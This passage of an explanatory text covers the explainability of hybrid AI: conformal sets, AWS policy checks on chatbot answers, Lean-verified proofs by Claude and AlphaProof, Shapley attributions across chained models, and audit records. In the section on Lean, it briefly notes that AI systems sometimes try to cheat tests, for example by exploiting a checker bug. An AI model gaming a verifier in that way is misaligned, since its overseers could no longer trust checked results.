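Beaudouin and colleagues also mention attaching a confidence or reliability score to each decision. The simplest score is the network's own probability, but networks are often overconfident, so answers given a 90% probability may be right much less than 90% of the time. Conformal prediction uses the network's past performance, rather than relying on its stated probability, to produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

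Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, give the standard method for building conformal sets. It uses $n$ cases with known answers that the network did not train on. For each case, it calculates one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, which is high when the network did badly. To allow a miss rate of $\alpha$, it sorts these values from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $(n + 1)(1 - \alpha)$, rounded up, as the cut-off. For a new case, the set includes every answer for which one minus the network's probability is no higher than the cut-off.

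Suppose a network classifies traffic lights as red, amber or green, and an engineer has nine test images with these values:

0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.60, 0.90

For a miss rate of 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth value is 0.60. The set therefore includes every colour with a probability of at least 40%.

| New image | Red | Amber | Green | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
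| Clear view | 95% | 3% | 2% | Red |
| Low sun | 50% | 42% | 8% | Red, amber |
| Heavy rain | 38% | 35% | 27% | Empty |

This works because, if the new image is of the same kind as the nine test images, its value is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. The argument holds even if the network is bad, but the sets are then larger.

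The set shows a user how much doubt there is and which answers remain plausible. In the low sun, a driver or a control program could treat the traffic light as "not green" without deciding whether it is red or amber. However, the set does not explain the doubt, and a set with only one answer can still be wrong.

The 80% is also an average over all images. If nine tenths of them were taken in daytime, the sets could contain the right colour for 87% of daytime images and only 17% of night images, and the average would still be 80%. The guarantee no longer applies if new images differ systematically from the test images, as they did when the Moorfields team changed scanners.

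In a hybrid system, separate sets for the concepts and for the final answer can contradict each other. Suppose a digit adder's set of sums is {10, 12} and its set of digit pairs is {4 + 6, 5 + 6, 6 + 6}. The pair 5 + 6 gives 11, which is not in the set of sums. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues remove every pair whose sum is not listed and every sum that no listed pair produces, and they prove that a single pass is enough.

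They tested this on a chest X-ray task in which the answer is the number of findings present. The average set held 2.9 combinations of findings, down from 5.3 with an earlier method that corrected only the answers, which makes it much easier for a doctor to read. The share of sets that contained the correct combination also fell, from 91% to 83%. That is below the 90% target for each separate set, because an error in one set can now remove a correct entry from the other. If the rules are correct and complete, the method guarantees only 80%.

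The sets can also reveal that a network has confused its concepts. On a digit task designed to cause such confusion, the system's single best answer was right 72% of the time for the sum but only 13% for the digits. The earlier method's set contained all 100 possible pairs of digits, which shows the user that the digit readings are worthless. The new method reduced the set to about 12 pairs, and 90% of the sets contained the right one. The sets shrank because few pairs add up to a given sum, and the network still read the digits no better than before. With either method, engineers need some images with correctly labelled digits to get this warning.

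## On the outputs: checking a language model's answers and proofs

The repair step in ROAD-R replaced forbidden labels with allowed ones, but a symbolic program can also judge an output without changing it. Engineers often have a language model propose an answer and a program that follows exact rules accept or reject it. Companies use this design to check chatbots' answers against their written policies, and mathematicians use it to check proofs. The program can give a precise reason for its decision, but that reason may have nothing to do with how the model arrived at the answer.

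### From a written policy to a verdict

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a policy checker called Automated Reasoning checks. The customer supplies a document, such as a staff handbook, and software turns it into a formal policy. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a policy contains logical rules, a list of their variables and, if needed, custom types for those variables. *VERAFI* (2025), a related project in finance, links the method to a 2025 paper by Bayless and colleagues. In that paper, language models write the rules in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for logical solvers, and keep a plain-language version of each rule next to the formal one.

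Take an invented handbook that allows paid parental leave for full-time staff with at least 12 months of service, and for nobody else. The policy needs three variables: whether the person is full-time, how many months they have worked, and whether they can take the leave. It has three rules:

1. Anyone who is full-time and has worked at least 12 months can take the leave.
2. Anyone who is not full-time cannot.
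3. Anyone who has worked less than 12 months cannot.

An employee describes their situation to the company's chatbot, which replies that they can take the leave. Language models translate the conversation into the policy's variables and separate the facts from the claim. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, can then check the claim with two searches. It looks for a case where the rules, facts and claim are all true, and for one where the rules and facts are true but the claim is false.

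| Facts from the employee | Can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Yes | No | Valid |
| Full-time, 8 months | No | Yes | Invalid |
| 18 months | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |
| Both full-time and not full-time, 18 months | No | No | Impossible |

The verdict names come from AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding*. "Satisfiable" means the answer might be right but doesn't follow from what the employee wrote. Here that depends on whether the employee works full-time, so the chatbot could ask. "Impossible" means the facts contradict each other, so no conclusion drawn from them can be trusted.

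Rule 3 is the reason for the verdict on the employee with 8 months of service. When customers test a policy, AWS shows them the rules behind a contradiction so that they can correct the policy or the test.

### Whose reasons these are

When AWS announced the product, it wrote that the checks "can explain why a statement is accurate". That wording is careful, because the checks explain the statement and not how the chatbot produced it. The chatbot may have guessed or repeated another company's leave policy from its training data, and the verdict would be the same.

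This hardly matters to the employee, who can see from rule 3 which requirement they don't meet, and can dispute their starting date or wait four months. But rule 3 doesn't explain why the chatbot promised leave to somebody with 8 months of service, so an engineer who wants to prevent the next mistake will need other methods.

### The translation into logic

The solver works only with the translated facts. Suppose the employee has worked four days a week for 18 months, and the company counts only five-day contracts as full-time. If the language models record them as full-time, the solver correctly derives from rule 1 that they can take the leave. The verdict is "valid" and the reason is easy to read, but the employee has no right to the leave. Marra and colleagues state more generally that a guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the formal specification captures it.

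A mistake in translating the handbook does more damage than a mistake in translating one conversation. If "at least 12 months" becomes "more than 12 months", the checker will reject correct answers about anyone who has worked exactly 12 months.

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* recommends a different test for each kind of mistake. To test the rules, the software generates scenarios, and a person judges whether the handbook allows them. A scenario in which an employee has worked exactly 12 months and can't take leave would expose the faulty rule. To test the translation of conversations, the customer writes sample questions and answers with the verdict each should get. When the system is in use, several language models translate the text, which gives some protection against a mistake by one model. But they could all translate four days a week as full-time,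 since many employers count it that way.

*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes two tools for improving policies that AWS added in June 2026. The first rewrites the descriptions of variables to make ambiguous translations rarer. For the leave policy, it might add the number of working days to the description of "full-time". The second works out which changes would make a policy pass the customer's tests. This second tool saves labour, but a wrong test could put a wrong rule into the policy, so somebody still has to compare the rules with the handbook.

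Some mistranslations don't change the verdict. If the models record 16 months of service instead of 18, the answer is still valid, but the explanation would give the employee the wrong length of service. The driving network that confused pedestrians with red lights had the same defect, since it made the right decision and gave a false reason for it. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which is about checking the actions of AI agents, mentions a method by Singh and colleagues for finding such mistranslations, in which a trained model compares each translation with a reference instead of looking at the solver's verdict.

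### What an accuracy figure leaves out

AWS advertises a verification accuracy of up to 99%. That is a best case, and a customer whose handbook has many exceptions and undefined terms should probably expect less.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how many answers the checker leaves undecided. If two checkers each examine 1,000 answers, the first might reach a verdict of valid or invalid on 900 and get 9 wrong, while the second reaches one on 300 and gets 3 wrong. Both are 99% accurate when they decide, but the second leaves 700 answers undecided, which the company must block, send to a person or let through unchecked. Designers can usually let fewer errors through by leaving more answers undecided, for example by requiring all the translating models to agree. AWS aimed its ambiguity tool at customers who "frequently encounter" ambiguous translations, so undecided answers are evidently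 a practical problem for some of them.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematical claims suit this design better than staff handbooks do because they are more precise. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People rarely do this by hand because there are too many steps. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs and a program for checking them.

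A user writes the statement of a theorem, which Lean displays as a goal. Each step of the proof replaces the goal with simpler ones until none are left. Suppose we know that *x* = 2 and want to prove that *x* + *x* = 4. The first step puts 2 in place of *x*, which leaves the goal 2 + 2 = 4. The second computes the left side, and the goal disappears. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) introduces beginners to a command called "sorry", which makes any goal disappear without a proof. It is a placeholder for work in progress, so anyone who receives a finished proof has to check that it doesn't contain "sorry".

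Lean converts the steps of a proof into a complete record of elementary inferences, and a relatively small part of the program, the kernel, checks every one. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the steps or why, so it is the same for a language model's proof as for a professor's.

Formal proofs can be very long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* points out that proofs for human readers skip obvious steps and build on centuries of published work, whereas Lean needs every step and only a small part of mathematics has been formalised. Anthropic's model Claude formalised the theorem in 11 days, proving about 30,000 smaller theorems and producing 13 million lines. When Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, tried to check the result, his computer ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a much larger one.

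Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean for training as well as for checking. A language model translated a large collection of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean statements. A second network then searched for proofs by proposing next steps. Lean carried out the steps and returned the goals that remained, and the search continued from the most promising partial proof. The network learned from every proof that Lean accepted, so people did not have to grade its proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest.

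Bad translations did little harm in training. If the language model changed the meaning of a problem, a proof of the new statement was still a correct proof that the network could learn from. In the contest, a proof of a changed problem would not have solved the original, so people translated the six problems by hand.

### Whether Lean checked the right statement

Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) lists four questions to ask about a formal proof, especially one written by AI: whether the Lean statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary language, whether Lean can compile the code, whether the code really proves that statement and not some other one, and whether the proof takes advantage of a bug in Lean. The last is a reasonable worry because Lean had such a bug in 2026 and AI systems sometimes look for ways to cheat a test.

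Buzzard's example for the first question is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem holds that if *n* is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. His version allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed although it is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed.

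Sometimes the formal statement differs from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

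Reading a theorem's statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the definitions are right, since wrong ones would probably have made the theorem false.

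### Seventeen million lines and no paper

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis places all the interesting zeros of this function on a single line, which gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that it ran to more than 250,000 pages, so a written version would have been of little use to readers.

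A day later, Lean's users certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers Buzzard's four questions in turn. The statement was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts in number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound.

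Translation, the weak step in policy checking, was unusually reliable here because experts had time to examine one short statement before anyone had a proof of it. A chatbot's checker has to translate new sentences continually, without human review.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 files in the Lean code, and nobody could have learned the argument by reading them. His own checks on all of them found no errors. With the help of three AI systems, he also began a guide for human readers. Its second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. A reader can see how the Riemann hypothesis would follow from those thirteen statements but has to rely on the Lean code for the rest.

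On 25 November a shorter version of the proof appeared, and Rubinstein confirmed that one too. It has 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, which shows that the length of a formal proof is a poor measure of how difficult its ideas are. At 50 lines to a page, the shorter version would still fill about 1,500 pages, in a language written for a machine. On the same day, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that there was still no complete explanation for people.

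### A five-page paper with a formal version

Anthropic's solution of the invariant subspace problem, released on 2 December 2026, looks very different. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. Mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace, and it helps them break a transformation into simpler parts. In spaces with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation over the complex numbers has one. The problem asks whether the same is true of bounded linear transformations in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a setting that is basic to quantum physics. (The subspace must be closed and must be neither zero nor the whole space.)

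Claude's five-page paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a transformation without any such subspace. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), the transformation is the limit of a sequence of simpler ones, built from increasingly large finite blocks. The proof then assumes that an invariant subspace exists and derives a contradiction. Claude's paper also acknowledges a construction that OpenAI had published in October for a more modest problem. OpenAI's construction keeps its blocks separate, while Claude's links copies of the same block through small disturbances.

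The formal version has 3,753 lines. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) ran it through three checkers and traced every term in the statement back to Mathlib's definitions. This was to make sure that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians had known the answer for more general spaces since the 1980s. The auditors also deleted the word "closed" from the statement, which makes the theorem false, and confirmed that the proof then failed. A designer of policy checks could run a similar test by changing one condition in a rule and seeing whether the verdicts change as they should.

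Here the paper explains the proof and the Lean code verifies it, so it matters whether the two contain the same argument, but no machine checks that they do. Anthropic's files list some differences, which Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes. The Lean version obtains the transformation as a weaker kind of limit than the paper does, and one estimate contains an extra factor of two. These differences are too small to cast doubt on the theorem, and because Anthropic listed them, a specialist can decide whether the paper is still a fair account of the checked proof.

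### What a checked proof explains

A checked proof establishes that a theorem is true, but it may not show why, even when the theorem is very simple. The sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. One way to prove this is to check that the formula works for *n* = 1 and that adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, turns *n*² into (*n* + 1)². Another is to arrange dots in a square. One dot is a square, three more around its corner make a 2 × 2 square, and five more make a 3 × 3 square. Lean would accept a formal version of either proof, but most people feel that the second shows them why the sums are squares.

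Tao (2026) drew the same distinction in November in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranking three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. A result about the Euler equations of fluid flow came first and had a readable proof. A related result on the Navier–Stokes equations came second because its paper was technically readable and its strategy clear, but it still needed a properly written proof. The Riemann hypothesis came last. All three had Lean proofs, so the ranking did not reflect how certain the results were. Tao expected the digestion to take some time, and saw it as an advantage that people could ask a human author questions.

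*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects other reactions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called a Lean certificate the strongest check available but wrote that "mathematicians of course won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean". He thought distilling the ideas would take years. Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* predicted that mathematicians would accept a verified proof before anyone understood it. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certificate by saying they looked forward to work that would help explain the new ideas.

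A formal proof includes every step, and each one is simple enough for a machine to check, so these complaints are about size and organisation. A decision tree with thousands of branches has the same drawback, as does the full list of rules first extracted from KBANN's promoter network. All three are exact records, but people need somebody to pick out what matters.

A readable proof can still be wrong. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the proof for months. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems within hours. Similarly, in 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer to the invariant subspace problem was yes, but a few days later somebody found a gap that Gallardo and Cowen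 could not close. Part of their readable argument was still useful, and they published it in 2016 as a new way to approach the problem.

A Lean file contains the steps that worked, but not the failed attempts or the source of the main idea, so it doesn't show how a model found a proof. What we know about the origin of the invariant subspace proof comes from the paper. Claude read OpenAI's construction on 5 November, and an internal research model had the proof on 14 November. These dates are useful, but they don't explain why the model thought of linking the blocks. For an earlier result on the zeta function, from August 2026, Anthropic kept the different tasks separate. Two mathematicians studied Claude's work to understand the new results and how they related to earlier research, while another employee worked with Claude on the Lean version. Claude's own account of how it reached the results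 went into an appendix. Lean can't check that account, so its faithfulness is as uncertain as that of any other post hoc explanation.

Even when a paper is published with a checked proof, it may describe a different argument from the one that was checked. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen studied OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result, from September 2026, and found that its Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is true, because Lean checked it, but readers of the paper are studying a different argument, which Lean did not check and which may contain mistakes.

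## Explaining a decision that passes through several components

When a language model writes a proof in Lean and a program checks it, the Lean file is the model's output and the checker's input. The Moorfields tissue map is likewise the output of one component and the input of the next. In such systems, what counts as an input or an output depends on where one draws the boundary, and so does the explanation a person gets.

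### A credit score on both sides of a boundary

A credit score is the output of one company's model and an input to a bank's. If the bank explains only its own model, an applicant may learn that the credit score counted most, which is true but doesn't tell them what to change. Running SHAP on both models together would help, but that requires access to both, and companies rarely share them.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, pass the attributions back from company to company instead. Take an invented applicant whose predicted risk of default is 20 points above a typical customer's. The bank's attribution assigns 12 of those points to the credit score, which is 600 instead of 700. The scoring company then divides the 12 points among its own features:

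$$\text{points for a feature} = \text{its effect on the score} \times \frac{\text{points for the score}}{\text{difference in the score}}$$

If a missed payment lowered the score by 60 and a short credit history lowered it by 40, the missed payment gets −60 × 12 / −100 = 7.2 points and the short history gets 4.8. The bank can name both reasons without seeing the other company's model.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee tried this on real loan data with three simulated models, two of which supplied a fraud score and a credit score to the third, a bank's model. The bank's model seemed to depend mostly on the two scores when it was explained alone. Passing the attributions back through the scoring models identified the features behind those scores, such as the age of the applicant's oldest account and the time since the last late payment.

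The division treats every point of the credit score as equally important, which can mislead. Suppose the bank's model adds the 12 points only if the score is below 650. The missed payment alone would lower the score to 640, while the short history alone would lower it only to 660. An exact Shapley calculation over both models would give all 12 points to the missed payment. Chen, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that their method lacks some guarantees of exact methods. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest using exact attributions or readable models where feasible. Their method also requires every company to cooperate and to compare the applicant with the same typical customers.

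### Merging explanations on a shared store

*On Explanations for Hybrid Artificial Intelligence* (Nolle, Stahl and El-Mihoub, 2023) defines a hybrid as any combination of two or more AI subsystems, even if all of them are learned. It distinguishes three arrangements. In a sequential hybrid, one subsystem's output feeds the next, as with the credit score. In a parallel hybrid, the subsystems work independently and a further step, such as a vote, combines their results. In an embedded hybrid, one subsystem calls another while it runs.

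One proposal for sequential and parallel hybrids is that every subsystem produce an explanation along with its result, and that an "explanation mixer" combine these explanations into one. The subsystems would communicate through a blackboard, a shared database with one part for data and results and another for explanations. A program written for the application would turn the stored explanations into an overall account, using an ontology to match the subsystems' terms.

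*HAI-x*, a project page of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), describes the project's test case, which is removing water weeds from lakes. The system has to identify which areas to cut and which to avoid, then plan the boat's work.

Collecting the explanations is easier than combining them. Suppose the weed detector reports dense growth at one spot because of a strong sonar echo, and the planner sends the boat there only because the spot lies on the way to another. Putting the two explanations side by side would suggest that the echo determined the route. To avoid this, the mixer needs a measure of how much each result affected the next step. Nolle and colleagues list how to combine explanations meaningfully as an open question.

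The embedded case is harder still, because the inner subsystem may run many times before the outer one finishes. A planner might call a network to estimate the cutting time for each of 10,000 possible routes, then discard nearly all of the routes. Nobody would read 10,000 explanations, but keeping only the one for the chosen route isn't enough, since a wrong estimate may have ruled out a better route. Nolle and colleagues could not say where the inner explanations should go in the outer one, and drew that part of their diagram with a question mark. DFKI's *AI for Waterway Maintenance and Operational Planning* reports that the project has since developed an approach that combines explanations from different subsystems, but gives no measurements and does not mention the embedded case.

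### Which inputs guarantee a decision

A mixer gathers explanations from every subsystem. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead works backwards from the final decision, explaining only the earlier results it depended on. This method is for sequential hybrids like the digit adder.

The method looks for an abductive explanation. This is a set of inputs that guarantees the decision whatever values the other inputs take, and from which nothing can be removed without losing the guarantee. If $v$ is the case to explain, $\kappa$ is the model and $X$ is the set, the guarantee is

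$$\text{for every } x: \quad \text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X, \text{ then } \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

A set from which nothing can be removed does not necessarily have the fewest members, although people sometimes call it the smallest such set. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) distinguishes the two.

A simplified version of one of Paul and colleagues' tasks shows the difference. A network reads four handwritten binary digits, which form the numbers 11 and 00 (3 and 0 in decimal). A rule then computes whether the first number is greater, and the answer is yes. To explain the answer, we hold some digits fixed and let the others be either 0 or 1.

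| Digits held fixed | First number | Second number | Is the first always greater? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left digit of each number | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Left digit of the first number | 2 or 3 | 0 to 3 | No |
| Left digit of the second number | 0 to 3 | 0 or 1 | No |
| All except the left digit of the first number | 1 or 3 | 0 | Yes |

The two left digits are an abductive explanation, because together they guarantee the answer and neither is enough alone. The three digits in the last row are another, because they also guarantee the answer and the guarantee fails if any of them can change. A program that frees one digit at a time would end up with these three if it started by freeing the first number's left digit. For the rules, Paul and colleagues therefore use a solver that finds the set with the fewest members.

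The second step explains how the network read the two left digits. The right digits need no explanation, since the result would be the same whatever they were. For the first number's left digit, the method frees one pixel after another and uses Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks, to check whether any values of the freed pixels could make the network read something other than 1. If they could, the pixel just freed goes into the explanation. The same procedure then finds the pixels that guarantee the network reads the second number's left digit as 0. The four images have 784 pixels each, so if 300 pixels guarantee the 1 and 350 guarantee the 0, the full explanation contains 650 of the 3,136 pixels.

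Here too, the order in which a program tests the pixels affects which ones it keeps. If it starts at the top of the image, it tends to free the pixels there and keep those at the bottom. Paul and colleagues start with dark pixels and those near the edge, so that the explanation is more likely to contain the strokes of the digit.

The guarantee carries over to the whole system because the pixels determine the two digits and the digits determine the answer. Paul and colleagues also state that nothing can be removed from the combined set, which is true when the digits can only be 0 or 1, but not in general. Suppose the images show a 7 and an 8, and the rule tests whether they add up to at least 10. The method selects pixels that guarantee a 7, although fewer pixels might guarantee "7 or 9", which would give the same answer. The explanation is then still correct, but longer than necessary.

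### Two steps compared with one

Paul and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task. The first was to compare two binary numbers, as above but with three or four digits each. The second was to decide whether a string of up to ten binary digits fits a pattern, for example that it starts with 0 and contains two consecutive 1s. The third, inspired by the game Pac-Man, was to find the length of the shortest path the player can take to a flag while avoiding eight ghosts, given a picture of the 25-cell grid.

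Explanations based on the grid are the most intuitive. To explain why the path isn't shorter, the program removes one ghost at a time. If the shortest path stays the same length, that ghost was irrelevant. This leaves only the network's reading of the player, the flag and the remaining ghosts to explain.

For comparison, the team ran SHAP on each hybrid, treating the network and the rules as a single opaque model. They also tried a version that used the solver for the rules and SHAP for the images. The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation and the average time to compute it on a laptop.

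| | Two four-digit numbers | String of ten digits | Path on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the whole input | 6,272 | 7,840 | 10,000 |
| Two steps, both formal | 1,130 (2 min 25 s) | 1,422 (2 min 42 s) | 1,617 (8 min 13 s) |
| Two steps, SHAP for the images | 1,242 (1 s) | 1,570 (1 s) | 1,728 (1 s) |
| SHAP on the whole hybrid | 459 (21 min 25 s) | 435 (25 min 53 s) | 456 (20 h 46 min) |

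SHAP on the whole hybrid gave the smallest explanations by pixel count, but they were scattered over every digit or cell, including those that could not have affected the answer. The solver narrowed the grid to between four and five cells on average and the string to about three digits. Paul and colleagues judged the quality of the explanations by looking at examples and did not test them on users. Pixel count is also a crude measure, because SHAP produces scores and the size of an explanation depends on which scores one includes.

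The first step probably gives readers most of the benefit. "The left digits settled it" explains the rule completely and briefly. A list of 1,130 pixels is exact but hard to use, and it doesn't show why those pixels make the network read a 1. If the network misreads a digit, the method finds the pixels that guarantee the misreading. The method would also miss a reasoning shortcut, because it takes the names of the symbols as given.

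The mixed version keeps the short account of the rule and takes only a second, but it loses the guarantee about pixels. It may suit anyone who mainly wants to know which symbols mattered.

### How far the guarantees reach

The networks in these hybrids were tiny. The one that read digits had two hidden layers of ten units each. Paul and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to do each task without rules, but these were too large for Marabou to explain in a reasonable time. According to Marques-Silva, researchers first computed full abductive explanations for neural networks in 2019 and have made no observable progress on larger networks since. Splitting a task between a network and rules helps because the network can be smaller, but modern vision models are still too large to explain this way.

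A common compromise is to consider only small changes to the inputs. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, give an example with three inputs between 0 and 4 that shows what this does. In simplified form, their network chooses class A if

$$2x_1 + x_3 \ge 4 \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$$

For the inputs 1, 1 and 3, holding $x_1$ and $x_3$ fixed guarantees class A, because $x_2$ can't exceed 4 and the right side stays at 0. Fixing only one of them is not enough. If no input may move by more than 1, $x_2$ is at most 2 and $x_3$ is at least 2, so the right side is always 0. No input then needs to be fixed, and the explanation is empty. Small changes can't alter the class, but the explanation no longer shows which inputs produced it.

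For the four-digit numbers, a limit of this kind (0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) roughly halved the average explanation, to 607 pixels. A shorter explanation may therefore mean only that the guarantee covers fewer images, not that the network relied on fewer pixels.

The method also requires the network to read each input independently. If the network used one digit to help interpret the next, as a person reading messy handwriting does, the pixels for one digit would no longer guarantee its value. Paul and colleagues leave that case to future work.

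### Chemical names for the parts of a molecule

The explanation itself can also pass through several components. *Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability* (Himmelhuber, Grimm and colleagues, 2021) explains a graph neural network that passes information between neighbouring atoms to predict whether a molecule causes mutations in bacteria. An existing post hoc method, GNNExplainer, marks the atoms and bonds that most influenced a prediction, but the user still has to recognise that one marked group is a carbon ring and another is nitrogen dioxide.

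To supply these names, the team translated the molecules and the marked parts into the terms of a chemical ontology. The program DL-Learner then searched for descriptions that separate the molecules the network classifies as mutagenic from the rest, such as "has a nitrogen dioxide structure". It learned some descriptions from whole molecules and others from the marked parts only. For a new molecule, the system lists the descriptions that apply and uses the ontology to justify each one. For example, "has a ring of size five" applies because the molecule contains a certain five-membered aromatic ring, which the ontology classes as a ring of size five.

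The system also gives each description a fidelity score:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{atoms or bonds in the justification that GNNExplainer marked}}{\text{all atoms or bonds in the justification}}$$

A methyl group involves three bonds, so if GNNExplainer marked two of them, the score is 2/3.

In a test on 800 molecules, the average score for molecules the network called mutagenic was 0.96 when it was right and 0.66 when it was wrong. For molecules it called non-mutagenic, the averages were 0.82 and 0.44. A low score could therefore warn a chemist that a prediction may be wrong. However, only 55 predictions were wrong, and Himmelhuber and colleagues say the gap may not be enough to identify them.

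The score measures agreement with GNNExplainer, not with the network. Himmelhuber and colleagues assume that GNNExplainer is right, so the score does not detect its mistakes. A useless explanation can also get a perfect score. The description "has a hydrogen atom" scored 100%, and "has a carbon atom" always applied, yet neither does much to explain why some organic molecules are dangerous and others are not. Descriptions of mutagenic molecules learned from whole molecules matched the network's predictions only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Those learned from the parts GNNExplainer marked reached 77%, which suggests that GNNExplainer helped.

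Himmelhuber and colleagues were especially pleased with the description "presence of phenanthrene" because chemists know it as a strong sign of mutagenicity and GNNExplainer's output alone could not have revealed it. But the program learned that description from whole molecules, so it may reflect what the network used, or only something that often occurs in the molecules the network classifies as mutagenic.

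### Three kinds of record for an auditor

In drug manufacturing, an auditor may need to reconstruct a decision that involved a workflow, a language model and a set of formal checks. Rombach and colleagues, whose check on the severity of production faults is a filter at the outputs, propose a record with a separate layer for each of these components.

| Auditor's question | Record | Faithfulness |
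|---|---|---|
| Why did this step happen at this point? | Trace of the workflow | Exact, because the workflow determines which steps are possible |
| What evidence led to the judgement? | The language model's stated reasons and sources | Uncertain, because the reasons may not match its computation |
| Did the result satisfy the constraints? | Log of the checks | Exact for the constraints that the checks cover |

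Suppose a language model classifies a contaminated delivery as a minor fault and writes that the contamination affected only one sealed drum. The trace shows that the workflow called for a classification once staff had recorded the fault. The log shows that "minor" is a permitted answer. The remark about the drum may be the real reason for the classification, or the model may have followed a pattern in earlier cases and produced the remark afterwards. Rombach and colleagues want the record to state how far the auditor can rely on each part, so that the auditor doesn't assume the model's reasons are as certain as the trace and the log, which are exact.

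The workflow can also prevent some violations outright. For instance, the person who investigates a fault must not approve the remedy, so the workflow can withhold the approval step from that person. The most useful conditions are harder to enforce. No formal check can establish that a proposed remedy addresses the root cause, because that takes judgement, so the design can at best send doubtful cases to a person.

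Workflow software, formal checks on language models and methods for estimating uncertainty all exist. The labelled record that would join them has only been proposed, and Rombach and colleagues write that their overall design has not yet been shown to be feasible. Even with exact records for two layers, it may be unclear what can be concluded about the whole system. Marra and colleagues describe it as a research challenge to determine when guarantees about individual components extend to the complete system.

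### Checkpoints before the output

An audit record helps after a decision, but by then an AI agent may already have acted on it, for example by sending money. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, wants models to pass through readable checkpoints while they compute an answer. People must be able to understand each checkpoint without a separate tool, and changing its value must change the computation that follows.

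Yang gives the example of a customer's refund request, with a checkpoint at the refund amount. If the item cost €40 and the checkpoint shows €400, a person or a program could stop the payment and correct the amount. If earlier checkpoints show the right item and price, the error must have occurred in the last step. Yang asks for several checkpoints because a single one would reveal the wrong amount but not where it came from. The concept models of Koh and colleagues have only one layer that serves as a checkpoint.

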